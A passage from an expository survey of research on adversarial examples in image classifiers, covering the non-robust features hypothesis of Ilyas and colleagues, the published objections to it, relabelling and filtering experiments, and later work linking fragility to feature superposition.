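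A correlation of this kind is evidence for the theory, which predicted it and could have been wrong, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes fragility, because nobody assigned dimensions to these networks. Their developers mostly trained them against adversarial examples, which may well lower the dimension and separately raise the robustness. The sampling method could also produce part of the correlation. Every sample starts as random noise, which has nearly full dimension, and stops changing as soon as the network classifies it with high confidence. If images that the network confidently classifies as "cat" lie close to every starting point, the samples will still be mostly noise and so have high dimension. In that case nearness would explain the high dimension, whereas the theory says that high dimension explains the nearness. Salvatore and colleagues did check that distances from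 real photographs track distances from noise, but that doesn't settle which causes the other.

One of their own networks also doesn't fit the theory well. Its robust accuracy is 43%, yet its sets range from 1,397 dimensions for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples look like noise. Robust accuracy therefore rose from 0% to 43% with only a modest reduction in dimension, at least for some classes. The comparison with photographs is also inexact. A person would confidently accept images such as drawings of cats and cats in strange colours, so the human set must be larger than the set of cat photographs, though it surely doesn't include static.

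An experiment could test for causation, which the correlation can't establish. Someone could train a network to shrink these sets directly, without showing it any adversarial examples, and then attack it. Salvatore and colleagues argue that training can change the dimension, though not the number of pixels. If they are right about the cause, the network should resist the attack.

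## The claim that fragile features are also predictive ones

Small, coordinated changes to a picture can add up to change a classifier's answer, but this arithmetic doesn't explain why training produces classifiers that are so easy to fool, or why one alteration often fools networks trained on different pictures. To explain both, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns attackers exploit do predict the right label on ordinary pictures, so training for accuracy teaches networks to use them.

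### One sturdy feature and 3,072 weak ones

Most of the same group had already worked through the idea on an invented task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier receives one sturdy feature, which equals *y* 95% of the time and −*y* otherwise, and *d* weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean *ηy* and variance 1.

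Let *d* be 3,072, as many as the numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, and let *η* be 3/√*d*, or about 0.054. One weak feature on its own is nearly worthless, since its sign matches the label only 52% of the time. But averaging all 3,072 shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, about 0.018, and the mean of the average is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average is right with probability

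$$\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d}) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.87\%.$$

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 2*η*, or 0.108, which is about a tenth of a weak feature's standard deviation. Shifting all the weak features against the label changes their mean from *ηy* to −*ηy*, and the accuracy of the average falls to Φ(−3), or 0.13%. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and leave the accuracy at 99.86%. The sturdy feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.108 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only that sign is 95% accurate with or without the attacker.

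An accuracy of 95% is poor for a developer who wants the best test score. The most accurate rule for this task adds up how strongly each feature favours one label over the other, measured in log odds. On a typical input, the weak features together contribute about 18 to this sum and the sturdy one contributes about 2.9. The rule is right on 99.95% of unaltered inputs but on only about 0.6% of attacked ones. More data wouldn't help, because no classifier is more accurate on data from this source.

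Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier for this task faces the same conflict. If its error rate on unaltered inputs is *e*, and the sturdy feature is right with probability *p*, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e = 19e \quad \text{for } p = 0.95.$$

A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. When an input with label +1 and a correct sturdy feature is attacked, its weak features come to look like those of a −1. It is then indistinguishable from an unaltered −1 whose sturdy feature is wrong. A classifier that correctly answers −1 to the unaltered input will also answer −1 to the attacked one, which is a mistake. Robust accuracy is limited to 19 times the standard error rate because the sturdy feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong.

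Another theorem shows that when *η* is at least 4/√*d*, training a support vector machine (a common way of fitting a linear classifier) to minimise the average loss over the whole source gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss instead gives 95% on both.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training produced a robust classifier when it used only the pixels that correlate well with the label. Adding the weakly correlated pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness. They also found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training pictures were scarce, especially on digits, but reduced it with the full training sets.

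Adversarial training still lowers standard accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models, nearly all matched to the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models' standard accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the data and the perturbation budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model of any architecture had 99.5% standard accuracy.

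The invented task would lead one to expect this loss of accuracy, but the loss doesn't prove that photographs contain the same conflict between accuracy and robustness. Robust training may need more data than anyone has used. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task in which some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces a fragile one.

### Useful, robustly useful and non-robust

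Ilyas and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number. "How furry is it?" could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

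It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees with the label on average after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of permitted changes to *x*, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A *useful, non-robust feature* has a usefulness *ρ* clearly above zero but isn't robustly useful, even with *γ* = 0, so an attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong label.

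In the invented task, the sturdy feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which the attacker can reduce to 0.79. The average of the weak features, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.95, which the attacker can reduce to −0.95. So the non-robust feature is more useful without an attack. Whether the average counts as robust depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker could shift each feature by only 0.02, the average would keep a usefulness of about 0.60 and would count as robust.

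Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered pictures, which doesn't depend on the permitted changes Δ. Two features that predict the label equally well therefore reduce that loss equally, even if one is a pair of ears and the other is a faint texture. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) analysed the training process itself. They modelled a picture as a set of patches, of which a few contain a strong robust feature, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a faint non-robust one. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer network mainly picks up the faint features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens learning of the robust ones. The proof assumes that pictures are built this way, so experiments are needed to show whether photographs really contain useful non-robust features.

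### Filtering the training pictures

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. The network's second-to-last layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer computes the label from that list alone, so any feature the network uses must affect the list.

For each CIFAR-10 training picture, say a frog, the team picked another training picture at random, perhaps a truck. They adjusted the truck's pixels over 1,000 steps to bring the robust network's feature values for it close to those for the frog, and labeled the result "frog". The features that the robust network doesn't use were left over from the truck, and because the starting picture was random, they carried no information about the label. The team then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without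 adversarial examples, and tested it on the original test pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

The budgets in this experiment limit the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the picture. Each number runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and a change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a picture, moves each number by a little over two steps.

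| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on pictures filtered by a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on pictures filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

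Changing only the training pictures made an ordinarily trained network considerably more robust. The improvement held under attacks of up to 2,500 steps, and also when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to filter the pictures. The control shows that filtering alone doesn't produce it. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a later reply to commentators, concludes that no single part of ordinary training can be enough to make a network fragile regardless of the data, since this network's training included every part.

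The new network was still far less robust than the one that served as the filter, partly because filtered pictures differ from ordinary ones. At a length of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 62.49% on test pictures put through the same filter, compared with about 48% on the originals. The gap can be much wider at larger budgets. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which robust accuracy was 42.2% when each number could change by 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255.

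### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

The filtering experiment shows that the training data contribute to fragility, but not that the non-robust features are useful for predicting labels. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features reliably predicted the label.

They began with an ordinary network and a training picture, say of a cat, and chose a new label for it, such as "deer". They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network label the picture "deer", limiting the change to the picture to a length of 0.5. They stored the altered picture with the label "deer" and did the same for the rest of the training set. To a person, the resulting collection looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true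 labels.

They made two versions of the collection. In one, they chose each new label at random. In the other, they replaced each label with the next class in the list, so all cats became "deer", all deer became "dog", and so on. They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a part of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects, with a perturbation limit of length 3.

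| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The classes of Restricted ImageNet are very unequal. Dogs make up 118 of its 203 original categories, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if every category had the same number of test pictures. The relabelled training sets don't favor that answer, because random labels make all classes about equally common and the fixed rule labels pictures of other things "dog". Still, the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.

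The new network did much better than guessing on fresh photographs, so the attack must have added patterns that are associated with deer in unaltered photographs. Suppose the first network had instead relied on a fluke, such as a speckle that was common in its training pictures of deer but not in deer photographs generally. The attack would have added the speckle to the cat, and the new network would have learned that speckles mean "deer". That would be useless on fresh photographs, where the new network should then have done no better than guessing.

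The version with random labels has a loophole, though. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate it with a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes any connection between the feature and the new label. The attack then moves the feature 0.1 towards the new label in every picture, which creates a weak but consistent connection. A network could learn from this that positive values mean cat and negative values mean dog, and so label real cats and dogs correctly. Some of the 63.3% accuracy might therefore come from robust features that leaked into the training data.

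The fixed rule closes the loophole. If all cats become "dog" and all dogs become "cat", the robust feature has a correlation of −1 with the new label, and the attack can only weaken this to −0.9. A network that learns the feature from such pictures will associate it with the wrong animal and misclassify real cats and dogs. Robust features can therefore only lower the score on this version. Its 43.7% is better evidence than the other version's higher score because it must come from non-robust features that outweighed the robust ones.

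Ilyas and colleagues checked this by counting how often the network's answers on unaltered test pictures followed the fixed rule, such as "deer" for a cat. The network gave the shifted label for 16.2% of the pictures and the true label for 43.7%. They also rebuilt the set using an adversarially trained network. Small changes seldom alter that network's answers, so the altered pictures should contain little that predicts the new label except the robust features of the old class. A network trained on this set learned the rule, giving the shifted label for 65.5% of test pictures and the true one for 5.8%. With random labels, a set built this way still gave 25.2% accuracy, which suggests that leakage occurs but is too small to account for the 63.3%.

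The 43.7% against 16.2% shows that a network can learn non-robust features even when more visible ones are available. It doesn't establish that networks generally prefer non-robust features, even though either kind would have fitted the training set. The attack pushes each picture as far as it can towards the new label, so the altered pictures may well contain stronger non-robust patterns than ordinary photographs do.

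Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones, though they argue that some adversarial examples use no predictive features. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label version on five sets of small medical images. The new network reached 59.24% on tissue slides (guessing gives 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (guessing gives 50%). They didn't assign labels by a fixed rule, so some leakage is possible here too.

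### Why the same changes fool different networks

If adversarial examples exploit useful non-robust features, they should transfer between networks trained on separate samples from the same source, as Szegedy and colleagues found with digit networks that had no training pictures in common. Such samples contain the same regularities, so the networks will tend to learn the same features, and a change that reverses a feature will affect every network that relies on it. In the task with 3,072 weak features, any classifier with 99% accuracy has to use the weak ones, so an attacker who shifts them all against the label doesn't need to know which classifier is being attacked.

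Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of this explanation. They trained five architectures on the set of altered pictures with fixed labels, which they had made with one network. An architecture that does well on ordinary test pictures after this training must be good at learning the original network's non-robust features. Ordinary networks with that architecture should then be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original. The results matched this prediction, even when the researchers counted only the cases where the second network gave the label the attacker had aimed for. Five architectures are not many, but a theory of random flaws gives no reason to expect any such relation.

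### A score earned by real regularities

The relabelling experiments show that the patterns attackers exploit also predict labels on new photographs. The networks trained on random and fixed labels scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later. These results confirm that a high score on unseen pictures doesn't come from luck, or from overfitting to the training pictures or to a much-used test set.

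Classifying new photographs of cats correctly doesn't show that a network has learned what a cat is. The network with fixed labels was trained only on pictures whose labels a person would reject, yet it classified more than 40% of new photographs correctly. Patterns that people neither use nor notice can therefore raise a test score, and the score doesn't separate their contribution from that of features such as ears and whiskers. This is harder to guard against than a classifier that recognises cats by the sofas they sit on, because a careful developer can notice the sofas in the pictures.

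These results don't show that non-robust features account for most of an ordinary network's 95% accuracy. The adversarially trained network, which relies on them far less, scored 90.83% on the same test, so robust features could be enough for most of the correct answers. Non-robust features are also useful only on average. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only the ordinary network was right on about 10% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, and only the robust one on about 4.3%. The paper argues that in many of the latter cases, fragile patterns misled the ordinary network without any attacker.

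Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people choose which changes count as small. They formalized this with two classes of normally distributed data. For example, the classes might have means of +1 and −1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and means of +0.05 and −0.05 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The second difference is tiny to a person who measures distance in pixels. Relative to the spread of the data, however, it is five times as large as the first, and the most accurate classifier gives that direction 500 times the weight. Moving an input by 0.1 in that direction is enough to reverse the evidence it provides. In this model, adversarial training in effect treats the data as more spread out than they are, so the narrow direction loses most of its advantage.

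The regularities hold only for pictures from the same source as the test set. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on their medical images, first on the standard test sets and then on versions with noise, blur, altered contrast and similar damage. The adversarially trained networks were 2 to 12 points less accurate on the standard tests. On the damaged pictures, they were more accurate for every set except the pneumonia X-rays, one of the five. They scored 60.90% on retinal scans, against 27.72% for the ordinary networks, and 45.78% against 24.89% on tissue slides. Adversarial training does not always help with damaged pictures, since Mądry's adversarially trained digit network did worse than an ordinary one in heavy noise.

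## Objections to the feature account and rival explanations

Ilyas and colleagues published their case for useful but fragile features in May 2019. By August, the online journal *Distill* had collected six comments on it, with the authors' replies. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first and rebuilt the relabelling experiments themselves. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues record in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that both found the same effect and nobody's replication failed, so the dispute was about how to interpret the experiments.

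In this debate, a "bug" is a sensitivity peculiar to one trained network and unrelated to what predicts labels on new pictures. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said that removing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable, as long as the networks also learn fragile features. They had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they result purely from the data. Many readers had understandably taken the paper to say that adversarial examples are never bugs, since its abstract says they "can be directly attributed to the presence of *non-robust features*".

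### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

An attack that makes a network label a dog "plane" may tint the picture blue, because planes usually appear against the sky. Blue really does help to identify planes, so another network could learn something from the altered picture. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that avoid this. Nakkiran trained a target network *f* and ten more networks *f*₁ to *f*₁₀ that differed in their random starting weights, then looked for small changes that lower

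$$\text{loss}(f, x, \text{plane}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\text{loss}(f_i, x, \text{dog}).$$

The first term rewards changes that make the target network output "plane", and the second rewards changes that keep the other ten networks' output as "dog". Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained network, then repeated the relabelling experiment using the fixed rule that gives each class the label of the next one.

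| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target | Fools a new network | True labels after training on the altered set | Shifted labels after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8/255 per number | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per number | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

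Nakkiran's adversarial examples fool the network they target almost every time but rarely fool others. A network trained on them learns to predict the shifted labels, so it misclassifies almost all unaltered photographs.

The fixed rule leaves one doubt, because the search also pushes the ten other networks towards "dog", which may strengthen the dog patterns in the picture and make the shifted rule easier to learn. Crawford and colleagues ran a version with random new labels, so the old class did not predict the new one. The resulting network had 11.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 62.0% for the usual attack and 10% for guessing. So the altered pictures contain almost nothing about the target class that another network can learn.

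Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and argued that it supports their explanation of transfer, since the examples that don't transfer are also the ones networks don't learn from. They also cited their own fixed-rule experiment, where the network gave more true labels than shifted ones, as evidence that networks can rely more on fragile features than on robust ones. This argument is weaker, because in Nakkiran's replication at 8/255 the network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the true label 23.7%. Which kind of feature has more influence evidently depends on the details of the attack.

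Nakkiran also invented a task in which the data have no fragile patterns to exploit. Each picture is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can tell the two apart even when an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile later, when it bent its boundary around individual mislabelled pictures.

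Nakkiran's last objection was that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define a second function that agrees with it on every picture the data source can produce but has the opposite value on nearby pictures that never occur. The second function predicts labels just as well, but a small change to the picture reverses its value, so it counts as useful and non-robust. Every data source then has such features, so their existence shows nothing about photographs.

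In the revised paper, Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is looser than the idea behind it, and discuss a similar construction by Goh that combines a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. They answer that their experiments rule it out, because an attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the fixed-label pictures would then have failed on new photographs. The actual network got 43.7% of them right. This seems a good answer, though it means that the case for fragile features depends on the relabelling experiment, and the definition adds little support.

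### Leaks and imitation

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much leaked robust features could contribute to the random-label result. Goh took ten provably robust features, one for each CIFAR-10 class, from a robust linear classifier, then trained another linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only these features. It got 23.5% of ordinary test pictures right when the training labels were random and 6.81% when they were fixed.

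Goh compared the 23.5% with 88%, which is the accuracy for Restricted ImageNet. The correct comparison is with the CIFAR-10 network's 63.3%, so leakage could account for about a quarter of that network's advantage over guessing. The share could be larger, because a deep network could use robust features that a linear model can't. With fixed labels, the score was below the 10% expected from guessing, so Goh found no sign of leakage and concluded that fragile features plausibly supply most of the accuracy in that version. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed that version to prevent leakage.

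Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, proposed that the relabelling experiments are a form of distillation, in which a new network is trained to imitate an existing one's answers. Wallace trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 training pictures. A new network trained only on the 18,768 pictures it got wrong, with their wrong labels and unaltered pixels, reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly.

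These results show that a network can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial changes to the pictures. Another network's mistakes contain information about how that network works. If it calls a horse on grass a frog, a new network can learn from this that green backgrounds go with frogs. Engstrom and colleagues used this example in their reply, and said that distilling features from one network to another was exactly their hypothesis. They argued that if the first network had relied on flukes, a network imitating it would have failed on new pictures. They added that the labels on Nakkiran's altered pictures also match the original network's answers, yet training on them doesn't produce an accurate classifier.

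The experiments also differ in how the labels were chosen. Wallace's network determined which wrong label each picture received, so the labels could convey information about the network. Ilyas and colleagues chose their labels at random or by a rule, so the original network could influence the training set only through the small changes to the pixels. The result can fairly be called distillation, but that is consistent with the feature account, because an attack must have put the predictive information into those changes.

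### Patterns too fine for people to notice

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer objected that the feature account was a special case of what researchers studying distribution shift already accepted: networks rely on superficial patterns that hold in the training and test data, then fail when those patterns change. Adversarial attacks are only one way to expose this. Networks can reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only the photographs' high-frequency content, their finest detail, although the filtered pictures look plain grey to a person.

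They also warned that resisting tiny changes is a narrow kind of robustness. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine patterns but can make them more sensitive to broad ones. On images with simulated fog, which lowers contrast smoothly over the whole picture, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study more kinds of change, but said that most people had previously treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better training would remove, and that their own experiments gave a reason to doubt this.

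More recent work complicates the idea that fine detail acts as a separate feature. Zhang and colleagues took ImageNet photographs that an ordinary network had misclassified but a robust one had not, and removed the fine detail. The ordinary network then classified up to 31.8% of them correctly. Some improvement was inevitable, because the pictures had been selected for that network's errors and its accuracy on them started at zero. A second, more informative experiment showed that the misleading detail works only in combination with the rest of its own picture. When the team combined the fine detail of a misclassified picture with the coarse structure of a correctly classified one, the network gave the old wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. When they reassembled a misclassified picture from its own parts, the error persisted 99.9% of the time.

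### Features that depend on the way of learning

All the relabelling experiments used supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns in other ways. They compared supervised learning with three methods that need no labels:

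- Contrastive learning trains a network to describe two altered versions of the same picture similarly.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

The team used the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues to make two training sets, one with an adversarially trained network and one with an ordinary network. The ordinary network's set carries mostly fragile features of the labelled class. They trained a network on each set by each of the four methods, then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representation of the pictures. To measure the relative usefulness of the features, they divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached with unfiltered pictures. They took the lowest of the four values as the overall score.

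On CIFAR-10, this score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it was 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones. The non-robust features from Tiny-ImageNet had a relative usefulness of 0.645 under supervised learning but only 0.141 under diffusion training. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design.

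Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and compared them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures so that a network associates it with a label. The comparison goes too far, because nobody planted the non-robust features, and they predict labels on unaltered photographs. They are also of some use under the other methods. Even if a network trained on unfiltered Tiny-ImageNet pictures managed only 20% accuracy, a relative usefulness of 0.134 would mean an accuracy of 2.7%, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

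The low scores can also be explained in a way that is consistent with the feature account. In these training sets, a picture labelled "frog" may still look like a truck. A network that learns by filling in hidden patches, without seeing labels, will mostly learn about trucks, because its training gives the faint frog patterns no special weight. The experiment therefore narrows the claim that fragile features are useful but doesn't refute it. These features help a network predict labels when it is trained with labels, and an ordinary test score measures that kind of prediction. But a score that depends on them is weaker evidence that the network has learned anything useful for other purposes.

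Li and colleagues also questioned whether training on the filtered images makes networks robust. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, a supervised network trained on them had 14.35% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 12.37% under a stronger set of attacks. In a separate comparison using contrastive learning, accuracy under attack was 0.23%. They inferred that the data can't be the only source of fragility.

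### Sorting bugs from features

To estimate how many adversarial examples are bugs and how many are features, Crawford and colleagues built a measure from Nakkiran's idea that bugs don't affect other networks. They trained four more networks with the same design as the one under attack but different random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. For each successful adversarial example, they computed the distance between the average output on the original picture and on the altered one, then divided it by the typical distance between unaltered pictures of the two classes.

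Suppose an attack makes a network classify a picture of a cat as a deer. A value near 1 means that the attack changes other networks' responses to the picture about as much as replacing the cat with a deer would, so it has changed features the networks share. A value near 0 means that their responses barely change. For CIFAR-10 networks, the table gives the share of successful examples with values below 0.10, which are probably bugs.

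| Budget | Ordinary network: robust accuracy | Ordinary network: probable bugs | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: probable bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

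Weak attacks on an ordinary network mostly find bugs, while strong ones almost always change shared features. Bugs still exist at larger budgets, since every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255. At 8/255, Nakkiran's search found examples that don't transfer for 98.6% of pictures, whereas Crawford and colleagues classed only 0.2% as probable bugs. Their figures describe what a standard attack finds when nothing steers it away from features.

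The 0.10 cut-off is a convention, and Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to form a continuum. Their measure would also count a flaw as a feature if every network of the same design shared it. But a second test supports the distinction between bugs and features. They randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial pictures, as they had with the training pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those built not to transfer reverted to the original label.

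The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves change slightly. At 3/255, it cut the share of probable bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%. Yet the smallest change that reversed shared features stayed at about 0.013 per number, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. So a developer can remove many of the bugs without making the features any less fragile, much as Engstrom and colleagues had predicted.

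Crawford and colleagues then returned to the filtered pictures. At 8/255, the robust network, which had adversarial training, had a robust accuracy of 61.6%. A second network, given ordinary training on pictures filtered by the first, had only 2.0%. If bugs caused this gap, most successful attacks on the second network should have found bugs, but only 9.6% did. The second network had learned fragile features again. When the team used it as a filter, the new pictures looked like those from an ordinary network.

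Their explanation is that a robust feature can be made up of many fragile ones, and ordinary training can pick out the fragile parts. A set of pictures doesn't determine which features a network will compute from it. This explanation answers Li and colleagues' argument that the gap reveals a weakness beyond fragile features, but it also weakens the original claim to have removed fragile features from the data.

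### Features that share space

The feature account describes patterns in pictures, but it doesn't explain how a network stores them. Many researchers who study the inside of networks think of a stored feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 units can hold only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can store more than 20 features if their directions aren't all at right angles, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

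Overlap causes interference. If feature *i* has direction *v*ᵢ, of length 1, and is present with strength *a*ᵢ, then reading off feature *j* gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small, because few features are present in any one picture and their contributions partly cancel. But suppose the direction for a cat's ear has an overlap of 0.2, positive or negative, with each of fifty other directions. (With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap can't be below 0.2.) An attacker who changes all fifty features by 0.1, increasing or decreasing each one so as to raise the ear reading, adds 1.0 to that reading, as much as a real ear might. Small pixel changes can defeat a linear classifier through the same arithmetic, applied to pixels instead of the network's stored features.

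Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and try to reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each is rarely present, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features occurred. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where pairs of features pointed in exactly opposite directions. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones.

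Superposition is hard to measure in real networks because nobody knows the full list of features. Gorton and Lewis trained a sparse autoencoder on ResNet18, an image classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few entries in a large learned list of features. Its errors were smaller for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial examples from a multi-step attack also activated an average of 351 listed features in the last stage, compared with 126 for unaltered pictures.

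The researchers could not test the more important direction, whether reducing superposition makes a real image classifier more robust, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They also measured it only indirectly. They could think of no other reason for the smaller reconstruction errors, but one possibility is that the outputs vary mainly in a few directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the stored features overlap. So the ResNet18 results fit the theory but don't show that superposition causes the fragility of image classifiers.

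Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer by building narrow layers into networks to force class directions to overlap. In an artificial task, the label was the class with the most total evidence, so the team could check that an attack had not changed the right answer. The networks scored above 95% but were still vulnerable. The attacks' changes to the inputs closely matched the theoretically best ones (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). As different networks' features became more similarly arranged, the transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on image classifiers with a narrow layer also had the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

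This explanation can fit with the feature account. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and found that adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak ones. With fewer features to store, they needed less superposition. The set-up nearly guarantees this match, because weak features never exceeded 0.2, while at the highest sparsity the attacker's budget works out at about 0.9, enough to overwhelm any of them. The networks also reconstructed their inputs instead of predicting labels, so the experiment can't show whether the dropped features would have raised a test score.

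### What the accounts imply about a high score

Several of these accounts can be true of the same network, but they have different implications for anyone who trusted its score.

| Account | Source of the nearby errors | Was the high test score misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional geometry | Even rare errors can lie close to most inputs | Not about how often errors occur, but it gave no indication of how near they were |
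| Useful but fragile features | Small changes reverse patterns that predict labels | Not about prediction on similar pictures, but it was poor evidence that the network uses the features people use |
| Bugs | Accidents of one network's training | Yes, about that network's reliability, since another with the same score might not share its errors |
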